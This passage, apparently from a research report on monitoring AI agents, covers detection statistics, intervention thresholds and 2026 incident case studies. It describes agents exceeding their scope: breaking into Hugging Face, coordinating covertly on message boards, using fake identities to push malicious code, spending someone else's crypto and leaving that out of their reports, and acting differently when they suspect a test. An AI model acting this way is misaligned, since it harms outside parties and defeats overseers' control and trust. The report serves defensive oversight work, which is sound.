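Scores were generally higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in the other two domains. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these figures, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool. Renaming the tool had a striking effect, even though its description and warning stayed the same. A monitor that relies on suggestive names could also be misled, so an evaluator should rename tools and files in some test runs and see whether the monitor's flags change.

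The effect of pressure is harder to interpret, because the agents under pressure also had more opportunities to use the harmful tool. The figure without pressure covers one round, and the figure with pressure covers up to 13. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each round would reach 49% after 13 rounds without any pressure. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra rounds. Many agents used the tool immediately after a new message, but a neutral reminder to keep trying might have prompted some of them to do the same.

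The models are also old, and the safe tool never worked, so the scores don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. In the office tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, where the official route was usually open, newer models took the forbidden shortcut in only 5.1% of attempts.

Runs in which an agent broke the rules to finish its assigned task are still useful for testing monitors. If the test set contains only thefts and clean migrations, a monitor can score well by flagging every breach of the rules. Adding these runs would show whether it can tell thefts from other breaches. The monitor should flag both, but the company needs a different explanation for each.

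### Instructed and spontaneous preparation

Almost all the harmful runs in a sabotage evaluation happen because someone told the agent to do harm. By contrast, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by its models, such as working with checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The models took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal.

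An instructed agent may be easier to catch than a spontaneous one because its prompt contains the side objective. It may mention "the second task" in its reasoning, which would give the monitor an unrealistically clear clue. Evaluators should search the reasoning for these references and also test the monitor on the actions alone. Models trained to avoid harm may also sabotage with less than full effort. In the AISI study, the monitor's miss rate rose sharply once the researchers prepared the attacks better, which shows how much the quality of the sabotage could matter.

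In other ways, the instructed agent may be harder to catch, because it has orders to avoid detection. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to meet a deadline may not try to hide it.

The timing probably differs too. An instructed agent has its side objective from the start and can spread its preparations over the whole run. An agent that forms its own plan may do so halfway through, for example when a login fails, and act on it within a few steps. A monitor with an average lead time of 20 steps in staged runs could have only two or three in a real case. Evaluators could therefore introduce the side objective partway through some runs, for instance in a file that the agent reads, and report the lead time from that point separately.

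### Agents that suspect a test

Anthropic also tests what its models do without a harmful instruction. One such test places the model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems, in which the evaluators have deliberately left openings. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic offers to approved organizations. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

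This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, while the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% may well be chance. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose the model suspected a test in a share s of the scenarios and never used outside access in those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios would then be

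3.1% / (1 − s)

The rate would be 6.2% if the model suspected a test half of the time and 31% if it suspected one 90% of the time. To hide a rate as high as Mythos 5's 39%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios.

Such a high share is plausible. In a different test, AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. However, a model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it is being tested may still act as it would anywhere else. Mythos 5 may also have been suspicious in some of its scenarios. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on what suspicion could hide under these assumptions, and the true effect could be zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company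 believes.

An agent that suspects it is being tested could also act more recklessly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent that thinks nothing around it is real has less reason to hold back, so a test that looks artificial could exaggerate the danger as easily as hide it.

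Evaluators can make agents less likely to suspect a test by building it from copies of real work, including the clutter and unfinished files that invented companies usually lack. They can also compare the agent's behavior in runs where it mentions a possible test with its behavior in runs where it doesn't. A difference would be informative but hard to attribute to suspicion alone, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. A better experiment would vary a scenario's realism while keeping the temptation the same.

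## Deciding when to flag a run and what to do next

Staged runs let an evaluator measure a monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest runs it leaves alone. To work out how often a flag will be correct in real use, the evaluator also needs the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful. That share may be half in a test set but is close to zero in a company's daily work.

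### How many flags are correct

Let π be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The monitor correctly flags a share π · Se of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − π) · (1 − Sp). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore

precision = π · Se / (π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp))

The table applies this to 100,000 runs and a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

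| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 8% | 7,200 | 9,200 | 44% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

If 0.1% of runs are harmful, catching all of them would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas increasing specificity to 99.9% would raise precision to 47%.

Neglecting the base rate is a well-known mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that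 people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

*PreAct-Bench* calculates its monitors' precision at a base rate of 8%.

| Model | Harmful runs missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |

Under the benchmark, a monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful runs and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of these models qualified, though Qwen3-30B-A3B came close.

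The 8% is the share of malicious requests among users' queries to language models, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as the closest available substitute for the rate at which agents misbehave. The real rate for agents could be far lower. At 0.1%, only about 0.6% of Gemma3-27B's flags would be correct. GPT-5.4's perfect precision is also uncertain because it is based on flagging none of about 500 honest runs, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 0.6%. At that false alarm rate and a base rate of 0.1%, only about one flag in ten would be correct. Since nobody knows the base rate for thefts by agents, an evaluator should report precision for several plausible base rates.

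### Weighing the two mistakes

Low precision doesn't by itself make a flag useless. Suppose the monitor estimates that a run will end in harm with probability p. If the company intervenes and the run is honest, it loses C_false, such as the cost of the interrupted work. If it doesn't intervene and the run is harmful, it loses C_miss. The expected costs are

- intervening: (1 − p) · C_false
- not intervening: p · C_miss

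Intervening is cheaper when p · C_miss is greater than (1 − p) · C_false, which means when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a theft would cost $50,000 and stopping an honest migration costs $1,000, the company should stop a run when the probability of theft is above 1,000 / 51,000, or about 2%. It should therefore stop a run with a 3% probability of theft, even though 97% of such runs would be honest.

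The formula assumes that the intervention always prevents the harm. Cheaper responses often won't, so the formula has to multiply C_miss by the share of thefts the response would prevent. The table does this with invented figures. Its last column compares each response with the one above it, counting only the extra cost and extra thefts prevented.

| Response | Cost if the run is honest | Thefts prevented | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the response above it when p exceeds |
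|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason | $1 | 10% | 0.02% | – |
| Withhold the permission | $20 | 60% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Pause the run | $200 | 90% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Stop the run | $1,000 | 99% | 2% | 15% |

Asking for a reason is worthwhile at a hundredth of the probability of theft that would justify stopping the run, even though it prevents only a tenth of the thefts. If the probability is 5%, stopping would be better than doing nothing, but pausing would be better still.

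In the planner's calculation for the database, the probability of theft after three actions was 17.5% with a prior of 1% and 2.1% with a prior of 0.1%. The company should stop the run at 17.5% and pause it at 2.1%. Under different assumptions about how efficiently agents work, the 17.5% ranged from 5% to 80%. Every value in that range justifies at least a pause, so the company could pause the run without knowing which assumption is right.

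The cost of a theft is often just as uncertain. If it were $500,000, the company should prefer stopping the run to pausing it when the chance of theft is above 1.7%. If it were $5,000, the chance would have to be above 64%. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) also includes the cost of operating the detector, which matters when a company decides whether to use one.

### Adding up weak evidence

Single actions seldom push the probability over such thresholds, but several together may. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test for observations that arrive one at a time. Applied to an agent, it works as follows:

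1. The evaluator chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, f, and a tolerable miss rate, m.
2. After each action, the monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the actions so far. The product is Λ.
3. If Λ reaches (1 − m) / f, the monitor flags the run.
4. If Λ falls to m / (1 − f), the monitor clears the run. Otherwise it waits for the next action.

With f at 0.1% and m at 10%, the monitor flags the run when Λ reaches 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Suppose the actions are independent and each is about 3.5 times as probable under theft, the same ratio as for listing the credentials in the planner's calculation. Five such actions give 3.5⁵ ≈ 525 and six give 3.5⁶ ≈ 1,838, so the monitor flags the run at the sixth.

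The database theft has only four actions before the transfer, and 3.5⁴ is about 150. To flag the run at the fourth action, the company would have to accept a false alarm rate of 0.9 / 150, or 0.6%. To flag it at the third, the rate would be 2.1%. Flagging a run earlier therefore requires either accepting more false alarms or seeing more informative actions.

Wald's limits don't account for the base rate. If 0.1% of runs are thefts, a Λ of 1,838 gives a 65% probability of theft. That is enough to stop the run in the example above, but it doesn't prove that the agent is stealing.

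Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test to decide between two fully specified hypotheses. Security researchers have used the test to catch intruders who try many network addresses in search of vulnerable machines. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues treated each attempted connection as an observation and needed only four or five to detect an intruder.

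The test also keeps false alarms from adding up when the monitor checks a run after every step. The chance that Λ ever reaches 1 / f in an honest run is at most f, however long the run. With f at 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 instead of 900, and reaching it still takes six actions.

Clearing a run is risky, though, because an agent could work honestly on the migration for an hour, long enough to bring Λ below the lower limit, and then read a file with planted instructions. The monitor should keep watching until the run ends. It could also reset Λ to 1 whenever Λ falls below 1, so that long honest work doesn't cancel later evidence. Resetting gives up the guarantee on false alarms for the whole run, so the evaluator would have to measure the false alarm rate again.

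### Actions that depend on one another

Multiplying separate ratios can exaggerate the evidence, as it did when the agent needed to list the credentials before it could create the token. The correct Λ compares whole sequences:

Λ = P(all actions so far | theft) / P(all actions so far | honest run)

The monitor can still multiply the ratios step by step, but each ratio has to take the earlier actions into account. Suppose an agent tries six logins in a row. The first attempt is 3.5 times as probable under theft, but after one failure, honest agents and thieves are equally likely to keep trying. The other five attempts have a ratio of 1, so Λ stays at 3.5. With a base rate of 0.1%, the probability of theft is 0.35%, while treating all six attempts as independent, each with a ratio of 3.5, would give 65%. If each later attempt had a ratio of 1.5, Λ would reach 900 on the 15th attempt.

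Dependence between actions can also strengthen the evidence. Honest agents may often create tokens and often install scheduled jobs, but rarely install a job that uses a token for the backups. That combination could be much stronger evidence than we would estimate from the two ratios separately.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio for whole sequences from data. A verifier model scores each step. After each step, a simple classifier uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability that the run will succeed, and the method converts this probability into Λ. To set the threshold, the evaluator records the highest Λ reached by each run in a separate set of successful runs, then chooses a value that few of them exceeded. If the classifier is poor, the monitor misses more failures, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

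The evaluator needs about 300 successful runs to be 95% confident in a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so a new model version or a new tool requires new data.

A simpler monitor may do almost as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, this monitor was competitive with the sequential method and raised correct alarms earlier. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. On the mathematics problems, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when it used a specialized verifier, but only about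 half when it used the model's own confidence.

Neither study tested agents that were preparing a theft. Since staged thefts may differ from real ones, an evaluator can trust the false alarm rate more than the miss rate.

### Five responses

A company can respond to a suspicious action in at least five ways, which differ in what the company learns and how much authority they require.

| Response | What the company can learn | Who decides |
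|---|---|---|
| Record the action | Whether the agent later uses what it acquired | The monitor |
| Ask for a reason | An explanation that someone can check | The monitor |
| Withhold the permission | Whether the agent finds a permitted way, asks for approval or tries to get around the block | The monitor, but a user may overrule it |
| Pause the run | What the agent has created and what it can reach | The person on call, or a program if nobody answers |
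| Stop and preserve evidence | How the run developed, but not what the agent would have done next | Someone with authority over the whole task |

Recording is the only one of these responses that doesn't alert a dishonest agent. Asking for a reason alerts it, but the answer can change the probability enough to affect the decision. Suppose p is 2%, and 90% of honest agents but only 40% of thieves give a reason that proves true when the monitor checks it. A true reason lowers p to 0.9%, and a false one raises it to 11%. With the costs in the earlier example, the company should withhold the permission if the reason is true and pause the run if it is false.

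Withholding a permission works well if the agent can continue without it. When Anthropic's filter for Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. In one case at the company, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the filter detected the mismatch.

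This response also makes false alarms tolerable. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the filter would wrongly block at least one action in 55% of sessions with 200 ordinary actions, if the errors were independent. If each block ended the session, most long sessions would fail. Anthropic points out that a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

The filter may do worse on unclear requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on four types of maintenance work, such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. The whole system let through 81% of the actions that should have been blocked and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The test included only 253 actions, and a language model initially classified them as acceptable or not, with human checks. Even so, a company shouldn't assume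 that the figures from Anthropic's own traffic apply to its tasks.

A milder restriction is to slow the agent while evidence accumulates. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines a sequential test with a limit on how fast a computer can open new connections, because self-spreading programs of this kind could infect most vulnerable machines within minutes. A company could similarly limit how much data an agent can copy per hour until someone has reviewed the backup token.

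Whatever an agent has set up keeps working after the agent is paused. In the database example, the scheduled job would still run that night, and anyone who had the token could still use it. The person on call should therefore also suspend the job and disable the token, using the ledger of everything the agent has acquired to find them. If the company stops the run for good, it should copy the logs, files and settings before cleaning up, because deleting the job could also delete the address where it was going to send the data.

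The company also has to decide in advance what on-call staff should do when they are unsure. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop an evaluation whose agents were misusing an internal server, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This makes sense when a pause would do much less harm than a breach.

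But OpenAI's target for notifying staff is also 30 minutes, so an agent could work for an hour before anyone pauses it. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

### Alert fatigue

Reviewers have limited time. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and specificity would produce about 1,008 flags from 10,000 runs, and only 9 would be correct. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take 84 hours, so reviewers would have to skip most of them or hurry.

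Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even with enough time to investigate each one. The testers in Anthropic's study showed a similar decline, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% later. If people reviewing flags did equally badly, a monitor that caught 90% of thefts would lead to a correct decision in only about 15% of thefts at first and 4.5% later. Reviewers may pay more attention to a flag than to a routine request, so the actual rates could be higher.

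People can also respond to fatigue by removing the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the attention it takes away from later alarms, which raises the threshold for involving a person.

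A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags. The first stage of Anthropic's filter is fast and deliberately cautious, and it wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower stage then examines only the flagged actions and reduces that rate to 0.4%. But the share of overstepping actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage also dismisses some correct flags.

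Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 22 language models: models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Requiring a monitor to quote evidence would make a reviewer's work easier, but although it reduced misses for safety and permission violations, it sharply increased false alarms. An evaluator should therefore test the monitor with the same instructions it will have in deployment.

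When there are still too many flags, reviewers should start with those with the highest expected loss, p · C_miss. For example, a 2% chance that an agent will leak the customer database should come before a 30% chance that it will delete a temporary file.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The company can wait for more evidence as long as it can still reverse what the agent has done. It can cancel the backup token in a moment, so it may let the agent continue while someone checks the token's purpose. But it can't retrieve the sales reports once they have left the company. It should therefore set a much lower threshold for blocking irreversible actions, and it can require approval for the most serious ones regardless of the monitor's estimate.

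In Claude Code's automatic mode, the filter never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. To send them, users must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

A short delay can make some actions reversible. If the company holds every large outgoing transfer for an hour, a reviewer can cancel it during that time, and the delay does little harm to a legitimate migration. The rule has to cover transfers by scheduled jobs too, because the agent may no longer be running when the data leaves.

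Stopping an agent can itself do irreversible damage. If the company ends the migration while the agent is moving records, some may be missing from both databases. It would be safer to block outside connections immediately, let the agent finish the current batch and then stop it. Evaluators can test this by stopping honest runs at different points and checking whether the data survives.

### Connecting flags from different runs

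A flag too weak to justify a response on its own may matter if similar flags appear in other runs. Suppose one honest run in a thousand tries to use a certain backup account. Among 1,000 independent honest runs, the company would expect about one attempt, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 100,000. Eight attempts in 1,000 runs would therefore need an explanation, even if each run looked harmless by itself.

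The explanation may still be innocent. Agents that use the same model tend to act alike, so a broken login could send all eight looking for another account. The company should first check for a common cause, such as a failed tool, a new model version or a file that all eight agents read. If the agents got the account's name from a note left by another agent, the flags belong to one case.

METR counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI now plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents or runs a reason to escalate an alert. It is also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a certain type at once.

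If pausing one honest run costs $200, pausing 200 honest runs costs $40,000. A company trying to prevent a $50,000 theft should then pause them all only if the probability of theft exceeds 44%. Disabling an account that the agents share might cost far less and would cut off every agent using it. The company could then pause only the runs that had already used the account.

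## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about early signs

In the best-documented agent incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open internet access. According to METR, the instructions allowed an agent to attack only its own target program, and only through one specified flaw.

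### From a spreadsheet task to a break-in

This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. "None reported" means the company's account mentions nobody who noticed or responded at the time.

| Date | What happened | What was observable | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tried to get around the network block through an internal package server, and failed | A failed request and a stray file | None reported | None reported |
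| May 12–13 | Agents left notes for one another on the server; one agent used a stranger's Hugging Face token | Notes in plain text; use of the token | None reported | None reported |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | Outside connections and more notes | An internal team, at around this time | None reported |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the server and created accounts | New administrator accounts | Nobody until July 5 | None until July 5 |
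| June 27 | Agents scanned the internal network | An alert from a security tool | On-call staff, who also found the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents brought the server down | The outage, then an unauthorized account | Incident responders | Took the server offline, canceled credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarted the tests; agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | Outside connections and messages | None reported | None reported |
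| July 10 | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on a public page and shared them | The message with the credentials | None reported | None reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Intruders in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Cut off access, then disclosed the break-in on July 16 |
| July 19 | Agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Unusual account activity | A security tool, then responders | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

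By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected this break-in to its own agents only on July 20. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

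### How much warning there was

OpenAI had 46 days between May 26, when agents were already using the internet against the rules, and July 11, when the break-in began. It had 14 days from the June 27 alert and 6 from the July 5 discovery.

Lead time usually ends at the overt step, but here the overt steps had begun before anyone raised a flag. On May 8, an agent tried to get around a network block by attacking an internal server, which is plainly forbidden even when seen alone. The 46 days therefore measure how long OpenAI had to prevent something worse, rather than lead time in the usual sense.

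The figures also span many separate runs. The agents METR studied started around 21:00 UTC on July 7, and the first intrusion succeeded at 04:38 on July 11, so a monitor of any one run had at most about 80 hours, and most had far less. Only about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly to over 90%.

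From May to July, agents carried over a habit of leaving each other notes on message boards, rather than a plan. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the server on July 6. But the research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using such boards, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the practice. A weekly count of runs with notes to other agents might have revealed the habit.

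People at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules on both May 26 and June 27, so detection wasn't the main failure. The information didn't spread widely enough within the company. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The response on July 5 was much stronger, but its effect was brief. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and later used a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had taken away the agents' access but kept the same model, the same kind of task and a shared server. A company that acts on an early sign also has to ask why the agents looked for access.

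### Why nobody could have named the target in May

On May 8, the agent was looking for online documents for a spreadsheet, and on May 12 another was looking for a protein database. An observer who correctly inferred these goals would have had no reason to expect a break-in at another company. Hugging Face first came up on May 13, when an agent searched its website because the missing file might have come from there. On May 26, agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the site. By then, an attentive observer could have listed Hugging Face among the outside services at risk, but OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in.

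An observer could reasonably have guessed the target from around 08:00 on July 9, about 45 hours before the first intrusion. By then, METR found, an agent had discovered a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the other agents for credentials to open it. Another agent posted working credentials the next morning, about 19 hours before the intrusion.

Using a stranger's token, reaching the internet through the package server and creating administrator accounts all went beyond the assigned task when they happened, whatever the agents wanted the access for. An evaluator with a list of what the task allowed could have acted on any of them without knowing how Hugging Face was involved.

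Goal inference has to model the situation as the agent understands it, because an agent may act on a false belief, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out the answers that would have earned full marks. They didn't submit them because they thought an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check. Many of the agents targeted Hugging Face to learn more about this supposed scorer. An observer who knew how the test really worked would have calculated that breaking in gained the agents nothing, and so would have rated it an unlikely goal.

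### What the agents wanted

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the period the investigators studied, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

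The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
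| Helping other agents | 21 |

Two-thirds of these agents wanted access partly because it might be useful for something. This is the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Many of the agents had no definite further goal to discover, which limits what even a perfect mind reader could have predicted.

Many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely stopped them, although one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset but worried that this might be manipulative, so it asked the other agents on the message board for consent, rather than OpenAI.

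METR's report is weaker evidence about the early signs than about the attack itself. The agreed review period began on June 26, and nearly all the records METR reviewed date from July 7 or later, so the report can't confirm OpenAI's account of May. The investigators had no mandate to judge the company's safeguards or its response, and they couldn't question the research model. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their text, though METR states that it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions.

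The AI agents that did most of the reading for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also hadn't checked the classifications in the table closely, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Fake identities in a British test

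The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that its staff ran 122 times across seven models, in a simulated network but with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

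These rates, 21% and 3%, may exaggerate the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. People who want to contribute to a project ordinarily learn who runs it and open an account, so a monitor would have learned little from the agent's first account, but a second account under another invented name is much harder to explain.

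Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The unauthorized actions began on July 25, but the first alert came on July 28, when general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, and AISI might have found out much later if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

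The agents had also never received clear limits. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, writes that AISI authorized attacks only on the simulated network but didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet. If the scope sheet had covered outside accounts and contact with people, a monitor could have stopped the agent at its first registration.

### A simulation that was real

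In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error let them break into real systems. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. The models' openness wouldn't have helped a monitor that also believed the environment was simulated, because that monitor would have approved the break-ins as the attacks on practice targets that the exercise called for.

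Before the runs started, an evaluator could have tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment. A successful connection would have revealed the error without requiring any judgment about the agent.

### A borrowed wallet and a German wiki

Grigera Naón (2026) describes another incident in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. On June 26, an internal OpenAI model was updating a trading app and had to test it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Testing required a fee in practice tokens, which had little real value. The agent tried to get free tokens, failed, and paid from someone else's wallet.

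Before the agent used someone else's funds, it checked 362 addresses for money, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Internal Model Uses Someone Else's Funds on Sepolia Without Permission* (2026). Anyone may look up a balance on a public cryptocurrency network, so a single check would mean nothing. But hundreds of checks, made just after the agent had failed to get tokens honestly, are recognizable as a search for somebody else's money. OpenAI learned of the case 91 days later, on September 25, when it extended its monitoring to old records. The agent never mentioned the payment in its account of the work, as Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* notes, but it had considered the ethics of what it was doing, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have had evidence to find.

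In one case, the signs were visible to people outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming as a private message board for roughly two months. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, and an agent had noticed the deletions by June 19. That was eight days before the alert about the network scan. An easy way for outsiders to report strange agent behavior might have given OpenAI an additional warning.

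### Tasks that nobody could solve

Many of these agents had something in common before they broke any rule: they couldn't finish their task in the permitted way. ExploitGym provides the best figures. No model had ever found a correct answer for 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this set. For a single task, the difference is

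(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Few signs in an agent's actions are likely to be as informative as whether any model has solved the task, and an evaluator can know that before the run begins.

Knowing that an agent has an unsolved task still wouldn't be enough to predict what it will do. METR says only that there were "tens of thousands" of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only 1,200 agents in total used the board, so at least 70% of the agents with unsolved tasks would have stayed away. They may have lacked time rather than motive, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets took part more often.

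AISI's case supports the same conclusion in a number of runs, where a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Evaluators can't remove every impossible task, because they often don't know which ones are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 remain unsolved by every model. Either the estimate is too high or some models received credit for answers they obtained in another way. It is more practical to treat repeated failure as a warning. After several failed attempts by the permitted route, the agent would have to report that it is stuck, and the monitor would examine new credentials or connections more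 strictly. Reporting that a task is impossible also must not leave the agent worse off than cheating would.

### Which methods would have raised a flag

Nobody has tested the methods in this table on the full records of these incidents, so the entries are judgments about what each method could have detected from the evidence described above.

| Case | Earliest useful sign | Likely to flag it | Likely to miss it |
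|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Forbidden internet access, then new administrator accounts | Scope sheet, comparison of system states, a ledger shared between runs, reasoning monitor | Inferring the final target |
| AISI | New accounts on outside websites | Limits on destinations and on contact with people, reasoning monitor | Comparison of states inside the test system |
| Anthropic | A working internet connection | A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the agent's control | Goal inference, or any monitor that believes in the simulation |
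| Cryptocurrency | A search through hundreds of wallets | Spending limit on the scope sheet, reasoning monitor | Goal inference |

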